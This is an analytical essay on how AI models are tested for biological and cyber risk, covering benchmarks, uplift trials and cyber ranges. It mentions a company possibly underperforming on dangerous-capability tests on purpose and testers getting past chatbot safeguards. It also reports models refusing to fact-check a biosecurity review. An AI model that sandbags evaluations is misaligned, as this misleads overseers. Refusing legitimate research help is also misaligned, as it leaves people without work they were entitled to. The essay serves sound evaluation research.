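Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a test cannot separate good models once they all score near the maximum. Ho and Berg found that this had happened to most public biology benchmarks by June 2025, with the VCT an exception. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), examined the problem question by question using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. Many tasks no longer gave any information about current models, but a harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers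 thought relevant to real risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide such gains because scores on the easy questions barely change. SecureBio adds that evaluators can keep an unbroken record if they introduce a harder test before the old one stops separating models and run both on the same models for a while.

A company may also write a test that its model is bound to pass. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's trial of whether a model helps people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and nobody could reach that if the scale ended at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale, so readers could not tell whether the threshold was reachable. SecureBio worries that, as scores begin to determine which safeguards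 a company must adopt, a company could deliberately lower its model's results on a dangerous capability test while the underlying ability continued to grow.

The most common complaint is weak construct validity, meaning that a test is a poor measure of the ability it is meant to assess. The developers of ProtocolQA, a set of questions in the LAB-Bench benchmark, inserted mistakes into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that invented mistakes resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI makes a related criticism in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026 with a new benchmark of 100 routine tasks. The company argues that earlier benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists selected for papers, while everyday results are often ambiguous or contradictory.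 The CVE-Bench developers found a more basic fault in one of their own tasks, which an attacker could complete by opening an administrator's page directly, without breaking in.

Even a valid test may not show when a skill becomes useful. Benchmark scores tend to rise smoothly, but SecureBio notes that programmers adopted coding agents very quickly once the agents were good enough. It doubts that anyone can predict the equivalent point in biology.

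### Epoch AI's critique of company tests

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about testing for biological risk. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered the VCT much more informative than the two other common choices, LAB-Bench and WMDP. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and it reminded them of a science quiz. Companies described most of their remaining tests so briefly that outsiders could not know what the tests measured. They withheld some details for fear of helping an attacker, but they also left out harmless ones, such as who had done the red-teaming. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

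Ho and Berg also compared the tests with the arguments of people who doubt that chatbots make bioweapons more likely. None of the tests measured manual laboratory skill, and at most they touched on how an attacker would obtain a laboratory. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some merit but might be overstated. They concluded that the tests neither provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make a bioweapon nor ruled it out. They therefore largely supported the extra safeguards Anthropic had just adopted for Claude Opus 4.

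Some of this has changed since June 2025. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists xAI among the leading companies that have cited SecureBio's tests in their model or risk documents, and outside testers now publish reports that include their methods and limitations. But the main criticism stands, and SecureBio concedes in the same review that the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk is an open question.

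That link is also the main theme of a literature review released in the summer of 2026 by Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence. In his post announcing the review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), he says it grew out of his notes on new benchmarks, trials with people, and companies' safety policies. He tried to have a group of AI agents check the draft's facts, but nearly every model he used refused at some point because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

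### A current suite of tests

A single benchmark covers one ability, so evaluators combine several. Cai, of SecureBio, describes the aim as one test for each capability, which evaluators can then combine to match a particular threat. A recent example is Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a fairly small coding model that Meta released for anyone to download.

Meta tested the model's biology in three layers. The first used public benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, and the second used private tests of skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, including the VCT. The third came closer to weapons. For one of its tests, outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote protocols for obtaining them, producing them and scaling up production. They then wrote variants for other methods and settings, bringing the total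 to 60, and the final test had 400 multiple-choice questions. This partly gives the weapons scholars what they want, which is evidence about more than one stage and about adapting a method to a new laboratory. However, the test involves no laboratory work, and each question is separate from the others.

To get the model's best performance, Meta tried various standing instructions, reported the highest scores and let the model write very long answers. It did not retrain the model to make it more dangerous, because it assumed an attacker would not be an expert in language models. That assumption is generous for a model that anyone can download and modify. Meta plans to explore such retraining in future tests.

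The model scored 23.8% on the text-only questions of the original VCT, about the same as the experts. It also solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, but did not take full control of any of the ten practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk, because three other downloadable models did about as well or better. The best of those, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had scored 40.7% on the same virology questions.

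This kind of comparison depends on which models are already available. In November, six months after Meta's report, Reflection AI released a downloadable model called Beam that scored 52% on the text-only questions of the revised VCT. The company likewise judged that Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar models. Beam's score would have been the highest in Meta's comparison by 11 points, allowing for the change in test version, but it tied for third in Reflection AI's. Both companies may have been right about the effect of their own release, but neither comparison measures how far the two releases together have moved the baseline.

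### Reading a test as an experiment

Steph Batalis, a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the problem is often how people interpret results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions that her graduate school's journal club asked about every paper: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? If treated cells contain less of a protein, for example, the treatment may have slowed the protein's production or sped up its breakdown. The measurement is sound in either case, but researchers would need another experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

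She applies the same reasoning to AI. A model that can spot an error inserted into a protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Choosing the capital of Laos from a list of four cities is easier than naming it unprompted, so a high multiple-choice score may partly reflect an ability to recognise answers. She does not mean this as a criticism of the tests. A well-designed evaluation can measure what it was designed to measure, and evaluators who are clear about what that is can see which test they need next.

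Meta's results illustrate how much the form of a question can matter. Its experts wrote two sets of questions on laboratory work, one with a single right answer per question and the other with several. The Code World Model scored 69.5% on the first set and 28.7% on the second. Guessing is easier when only one answer is right, and the two sets contain different questions, so the drop does not measure recognition alone. But publishing only the first score would have given a very different impression of what the model knew.

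## Why trial methodologists want experiments with people

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have a model and people who don't, so trial methodologists hold that only an experiment with people can measure it. A model that answers benchmark questions correctly may still be no use to a beginner who asks the wrong question, or who would have found the same answer with a search engine. It may also help people more than its benchmark score would predict. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) argues that people often get better information from a model than an automated test does, because they reword their questions, correct mistakes and follow up.

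### How a trial isolates the effect of the AI

Ideally, researchers would watch the same person attempt a task for the first time twice, once with the AI and once without. Since that is impossible, they compare groups. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't could mislead them, because the users may also be younger or more comfortable with computers. In a randomised trial, researchers instead assign the AI at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if their results differ by more than luck can explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

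The participants without the model form the control group, and the tools they are allowed to use set the baseline. One practitioner reminded Paskov and colleagues that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. An assistant will therefore look less useful if the control group keeps autocomplete than if it doesn't.

Researchers often express the result as a risk ratio, the share of people who succeed with the AI divided by the share who succeed without it. If 10% succeed with it and 5% without, the risk ratio is 2. A rise from 40% to 80% has the same ratio, so readers need the underlying rates as well. They also need a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval for the risk ratio includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the AI made no difference.

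Methodologists also want pre-registration, in which researchers file a dated plan naming the main outcome before they collect any data. Without one, a team that measures ten outcomes can emphasise whichever came out best, and a company testing its own model might be tempted to emphasise the least alarming.

### The first trials of attack planning

Two trials published in early 2024 show why these details matter. Both tested models from 2023, so their results say little about current ones.

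The first study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), reported on a RAND exercise in which 15 cells of people played attackers. Twelve of the cells worked on four scenarios. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The other three cells, all with a chatbot, had a different mix of skills. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, so a plan rated 9 on one and 1 on the other scored 3, where an ordinary average would give 5. Weapons scholars should like this rule because it penalises a plan with one hopeless part.

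The plans written with a chatbot were not significantly more viable than those written without one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a p-value of 0.64, so if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in viability at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. But only four cells worked without a chatbot, and each cell wrote one plan, so the trial had 15 results to analyse, however many people took part.

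One of the extra cells, whose members knew language models well but had no experience in biology or operations, had an average score almost double that of the corresponding cells. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explains that RAND added the cell partway through because other cells were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a cell probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. That reading is fair, but it weakens the main result. If cells differ so much, four control cells cannot reveal a modest effect of the AI, and the ordinary cells may have got less out of the chatbots than a skilled user would.

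The second trial tested people individually. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave everyone internet access and half of each group GPT-4. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks covering stages from the initial idea to release, and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. But the experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one, so the larger gain among experts may come from their knowledge or from the version they used.

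Answers written with GPT-4 were also more complete, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI suspected that part of this gain came from language models' tendency to write long, detailed answers, whereas a person using a search engine may find a detail but not record it.

### A dispute about one correction

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The second claim depends on a Bonferroni correction, which limits false alarms when researchers run many tests. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 0.05 level gives a false alarm one time in 20, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of giving at least one. The correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy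 would have been significant if it had tested only that.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had corrected for tests it did not need and, probably by accident, made a real effect disappear. The correction suits a researcher who searches many unrelated outcomes for anything interesting, but OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether the model made people more accurate.

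Marcus has the better argument about what the study was for. But he chose his preferred test after seeing the results, and some of his supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compares to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the GPT-4 group could have led on every one because it happened to contain abler biologists. He also points to a task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of 25 without it. If those five successes were distributed at random among the 50 people, at least four would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

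If OpenAI had publicly committed in advance to total accuracy as its main outcome, there would have been little to dispute. Marcus asks for a larger trial of experts with one pre-registered test. OpenAI objected to significance tests for a different reason, because they mainly guard against false positives when missing a danger may be the worse error.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a newer planning study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, set its criteria in advance. The study asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan scored each stage. They sometimes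 judged the instructions in model-assisted plans to be as good as a specialist teacher's, but the study confirmed a material gain over ordinary tools only for radiological weapons. This is good evidence for the methodologists' central claim, because a test of the instructions alone would have suggested danger for more types of weapon. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may have come from having another day to think.

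### Rules for the next trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a workshop paper, is the most detailed attempt to define a good trial, and it sets out five principles. Construct validity requires a trial's outcome measure, like a benchmark, to measure what the researchers intend. Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI caused the difference between groups, and external validity concerns which other people, tasks and models the result applies to. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim. The last principle, transparency, repeatability and verification, requires that outsiders be able to see what the researchers did and check it. Strength on one principle cannot make up for weakness on another, so even a flawless comparison is of little use if the researchers measured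 the wrong thing.

The paper turns these principles into 33 guidelines. Researchers should name one primary outcome before they begin, which would have prevented OpenAI's dispute with Marcus. They should measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups. The control group should have the same screen layout with the AI features switched off, because otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of a more convenient interface for the effect of a better model. Researchers should also state their conclusions narrowly, specifying the population, task, effect size, comparison and period.

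The paper's strictest guideline is a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual level, for novel claims that AI has an effect, on the grounds that early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. The paper allows a looser standard for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A p-value above 0.005 does not show that a model is safe. For claims of little or no effect, the paper suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect counts as negligible and then test whether the real effect is smaller.

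The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better. The guidelines are also a heavy burden for small teams. The paper proposes templates and training to reduce that burden, but rejects a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another.

### How many people a trial needs

The stricter level has a price in participants. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI and 10% with it, and that researchers want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

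n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two success rates, p₁ and p₂, are 0.05 and 0.10. The value of a depends on the significance level (1.96 for 0.05, 2.81 for 0.005), and b depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). The formula gives about 430 people per group at the 0.05 level and about 730 at 0.005, or roughly 860 and 1,460 in all. It divides by the square of the difference between the success rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

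Few trials are large enough to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000. With 55 people per group, a trial has about a 17% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level. The success rate with AI would have to reach about 23% before the chance of detection rose to 80%. So when a trial of typical size finds no significant difference on a hard task, the AI may still have doubled the success rate.

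Researchers who can recruit 1,460 people could keep the 0.05 significance level and raise the power to 95% instead of using a stricter level. This would take about 715 people per group and cut the chance of missing a real doubling from one in five to one in 20. People who fear releasing a dangerous model more than making a false claim will prefer the extra power to the stricter level.

Larger trials of dangerous tasks also carry more risk, because each new participant may learn something about making a weapon. Partly for this reason, OpenAI limited the number of participants. It also based each task on a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a single recipe. Harmless substitute tasks avoid the problem, but researchers then have to argue that success at the substitute is evidence about performance on the real task.

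### The Los Alamos case for watching closely

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a very small trial and came to doubt that large trials were the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model finished the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. This suggests uplift, but if four successes were distributed at random among ten people, three or more would be in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes do not show what a novice could do alone with a chatbot.

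The paper argues that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success in a laboratory is too hard to measure. It recommends dividing a task into stages, recording what happens at each, and watching how people use the AI. In the pilot, nine of the ten participants got through the first day, and everyone who reached the third day completed it. The groups differed on the second day, when three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the four without it.

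Close observation also revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but some people said that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

A methodologist would reply that variation between people is the reason to randomise a large number of them. With five people per group, one unusually skilled volunteer can change the result, and a detailed account of what she did won't reveal whether she would have managed without the AI. The two sides agree more than they seem to about the value of observation. The 33 guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, which are close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants from experiments with scientists.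 A small study can supply such evidence and help researchers design a larger one, but researchers can't tell from it how much the AI raises the chance of success.

If most people can finish a task without AI, a trial of it has little room to detect uplift, however many people take part. The Los Alamos team judged its pilot task too easy, though the help from experts makes that uncertain. The team expected that finding a task both hard enough and realistic would require a great many volunteers. As a less demanding alternative, it proposed making ordinary tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples.

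### What goes wrong during a trial

Most of the problems that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues in mid-2025 are rare in drug trials. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a developer can change a chatbot without telling anyone. One practitioner who was planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, under the same name. If such a change reaches all participants at the same point in the trial, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it no longer measures the effect of a single model. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, which researchers cannot arrange on their own.

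Control groups are also hard to keep away from AI. A patient who is not given a trial drug usually has no way to get it, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In the example above, if a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%. Researchers would then need about 720 people per group instead of 430 to keep the same power. The cheating would also make the AI look less dangerous than it was.

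Practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty at the end so that people could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Some teams remove cheaters from the analysis. The 33 guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group for the main analysis, because people who cheat may differ from those who don't. Removing them undoes part of the benefit of randomisation and may bias the comparison in an unknown direction. However, keeping them makes a real effect look smaller.

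Participants also vary in how well they use AI. A person who has never tried a chatbot may get little from one in a trial but a lot after six months of practice. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI found no sign that previous experience affected accuracy, but it had trained the participants and had too few of them to be sure. One practitioner thought that studies often confuse how well people use a model today with how well they will use it after several years, which is what a company needs to know before releasing it. Training participants makes a trial a better guide to that later use, though nobody can teach them techniques that users have yet to discover.

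Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot. Participants who expect the AI to help may try harder, and those without it may give up sooner. Blind grading, which OpenAI used, removes bias from the scores but doesn't correct for these differences in effort. This may matter less for predicting misuse than it would in medicine, since a real attacker would also know about the AI and have expectations of it.

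These accounts come from a narrow group. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and 16 took part. Of those, 14 worked at American institutions and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews therefore provide little information about trials run by AI companies, which include some of the most consequential.

### Why trials remain rare

Trials remain rare partly because they cannot keep up with model releases, according to model evaluators. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that four frontier models came out during a single laboratory trial. METR also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects on biology outside the study.

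Professional habits also affect how much researchers value studies with people. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They defined human research broadly, to include interviews and fieldwork as well as experiments. Respondents in every discipline valued such research and named time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles. Technical researchers tended to value it less than others did and collaborated less often across disciplines, though some criticized their own field's attachment to a single number. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were probably already interested in human research, so the wider field may be less enthusiastic than the interviews suggest.

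## Why security testers trust working attacks

Security testers can often run their experiments without human participants. To learn whether a model can break into a company's network, they build an isolated network and tell the model to break in. If the model takes control of the target machines, the testers consider the capability proved.

The best argument for trusting working attacks is that the test is nearly the same as the task. Ordinary software works the same way on a tester's machine as in an office, whereas questions about virology only stand in for laboratory work. Security testers, unlike biologists, can also run a whole attack, normally without harming anyone, because the test systems are isolated. That isolation can fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 a cyber evaluation led to a real break-in at another company.

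Success is also easy to check, because a program can confirm that the model has retrieved a secret string from the target. Experts don't have to grade plans, which they did in the early biology trials, and a sceptic with the same set-up can repeat the test.

Companies also pay people with this skill to attack their systems, so that they can fix the flaws those people find. A dangerous capability test on real software can therefore leave the world slightly safer, because the maker can fix the flaw it exposes. If someone found a better way to make a pathogen, they could not release an update to undo the discovery.

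### When the model does the whole job

Two RAND studies of the same hacking challenges show what testers gain by letting the model attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The 157 participants, half of whom could use models from 2025, attempted three attacks made up of linked steps. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

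RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the challenges for Claude Code, software that lets Anthropic's models work as agents. Models available in April 2026 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

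The follow-up had no novices, and a trial methodologist could fairly object to that. The researchers ran the agents themselves and occasionally had to deal with a stalled process, and they inferred rather than measured that a beginner could do the same. One model also saved time by building on what a different model had left behind in the target. But the attacks worked, and once a model can carry out a whole attack, it matters less how much the model improves a person's own hacking.

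### From contest puzzles to real software

The simplest practical tests come from "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. AISI has 95 similar narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time.

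*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends such contests for judging whether a model can devise attacks that a skilled human would recognise as effective. But these contests leave out most of what surrounds a real attack. Each puzzle is self-contained and tests a few skills at a time, and its designer has made sure it can be solved.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access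 to the network.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

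*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes other limits of the result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Software protected the individual machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models skip a stage they were meant to complete. A security tester could fairly still count the attack as a success, because real networks are full of mistakes and finding them is part of the job. But the result doesn't show how the models would have done against the network AISI meant to build.

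Tests on real software go further, because they use flaws that nobody planted and that, in some cases, nobody knew about. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, has 226 challenges of this kind on current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the top tier, "Elite". Below that tier the difficulty labels, which are predictions, are of little use. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on "Easy", "Medium" and "Hard". Realistic tests have this drawback because testers who have planted no flaws cannot be sure how hard a challenge is. A failure may also mean that there was no flaw to find.

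### What counts as a hardened target

Working attacks settled whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had. By then, in expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

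Irregular tested the same model and concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view. All three had seen the model succeed at something difficult, but they had used different targets and had no common definition of "hardened". A working attack proves that its target can be breached, but people can still disagree about which other systems that target represents.

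Leaked answers can also inflate test scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports a score of 39% on that version. The drop might reflect leaked answers in the old test or harder flaws in the new one. Either way, the second score better indicates what the model could do with a flaw it had not seen before. Two of the flaws the model used were unknown even to the software's makers.

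### Measuring difficulty in expert hours

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks are, and AISI measures difficulty by the time an expert would need. It has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and uses estimates for the rest. From a model's results it then works out the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, known as its time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

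AISI can use the measure to describe progress in a unit that people outside the field understand. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for its own baselines and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

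Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend, and the measure began to fail. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The long tasks also have the fewest expert timings, so the estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. The time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily solve some that take people much longer.

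The same tests can show how soon a capability will spread. In July 2026 AISI found that the best model anyone could download was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap holds, defenders will have about half a year after a demonstration on a restricted model to prepare for a downloadable model with the same capability.

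### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

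Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws was right. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks they used were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

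The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, because models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark that measured the skill. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and the comparison lacks a control group because nobody had given an older model the same budget and the same code.

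The curl project came close to such a test. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on the heavily audited software before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, though there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that the new model was probably better because it raised fewer false alarms and could better judge which flaws were serious.

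### An older agreement about proof

The security community had rules for handling working attacks long before language models existed. Knowledge of a flaw is dangerous until the software's maker fixes the flaw, but the maker may feel little urgency unless the finder can go public. Under a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, with enough evidence for the maker to reproduce it. The maker gets time to fix it, and then the details become public.

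The usual limit is 90 days, according to Tech Brew, and it has been disputed. In 2015 Google enforced its deadline strictly and published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Google then added a short grace period for makers whose fix was almost ready. The arrangement is a good example of what Galison called a trading zone. The finder and the maker may distrust each other and disagree about how serious a flaw is, but they have agreed on what a report must contain and when it can be made public.

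AI developers have adopted these rules for the flaws their models find. OpenAI published a policy in June 2025 because it expected more capable AI to make one necessary (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that the company has permission to examine.

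Anthropic has described how the rules worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. After Claude found a flaw, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, one of them on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of Firefox. They then sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix. By that time Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without confirming each case. Mozilla had lowered the standard of proof, which was reasonable because it could check the findings itself.

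Other projects may not have the staff for that. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, about one in eight. Some of the rest had no doubt been disclosed recently, but the 90-day deadline was designed for people who find flaws one at a time. In June, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the deadline without publication, and that Anthropic's policy contradicted itself about when it would publish. Publishing on time could expose everyone who uses the unrepaired software. Waiting removes the pressure on maintainers to repair it, and leaves outsiders to take the AI developer's word for what its model found.

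### What a working attack leaves open

A single success can show that a model has a capability, which even a long run of failures cannot rule out. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and an attacker may be able to try many more than ten times. A model may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Mythos Preview at first could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version of the same model later finished the range in three of ten attempts.

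The way testers count successes can affect a result as much as the model does. AISI usually reports an average over attempts, while OpenAI gives a model credit for one of its own ranges if any of 16 attempts works, according to the appendix of Epoch AI's review. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time scores 20% by AISI's method and has a 97% chance of getting credit by OpenAI's. OpenAI's method suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the average is more informative when each failed attempt may alert the network's defenders.

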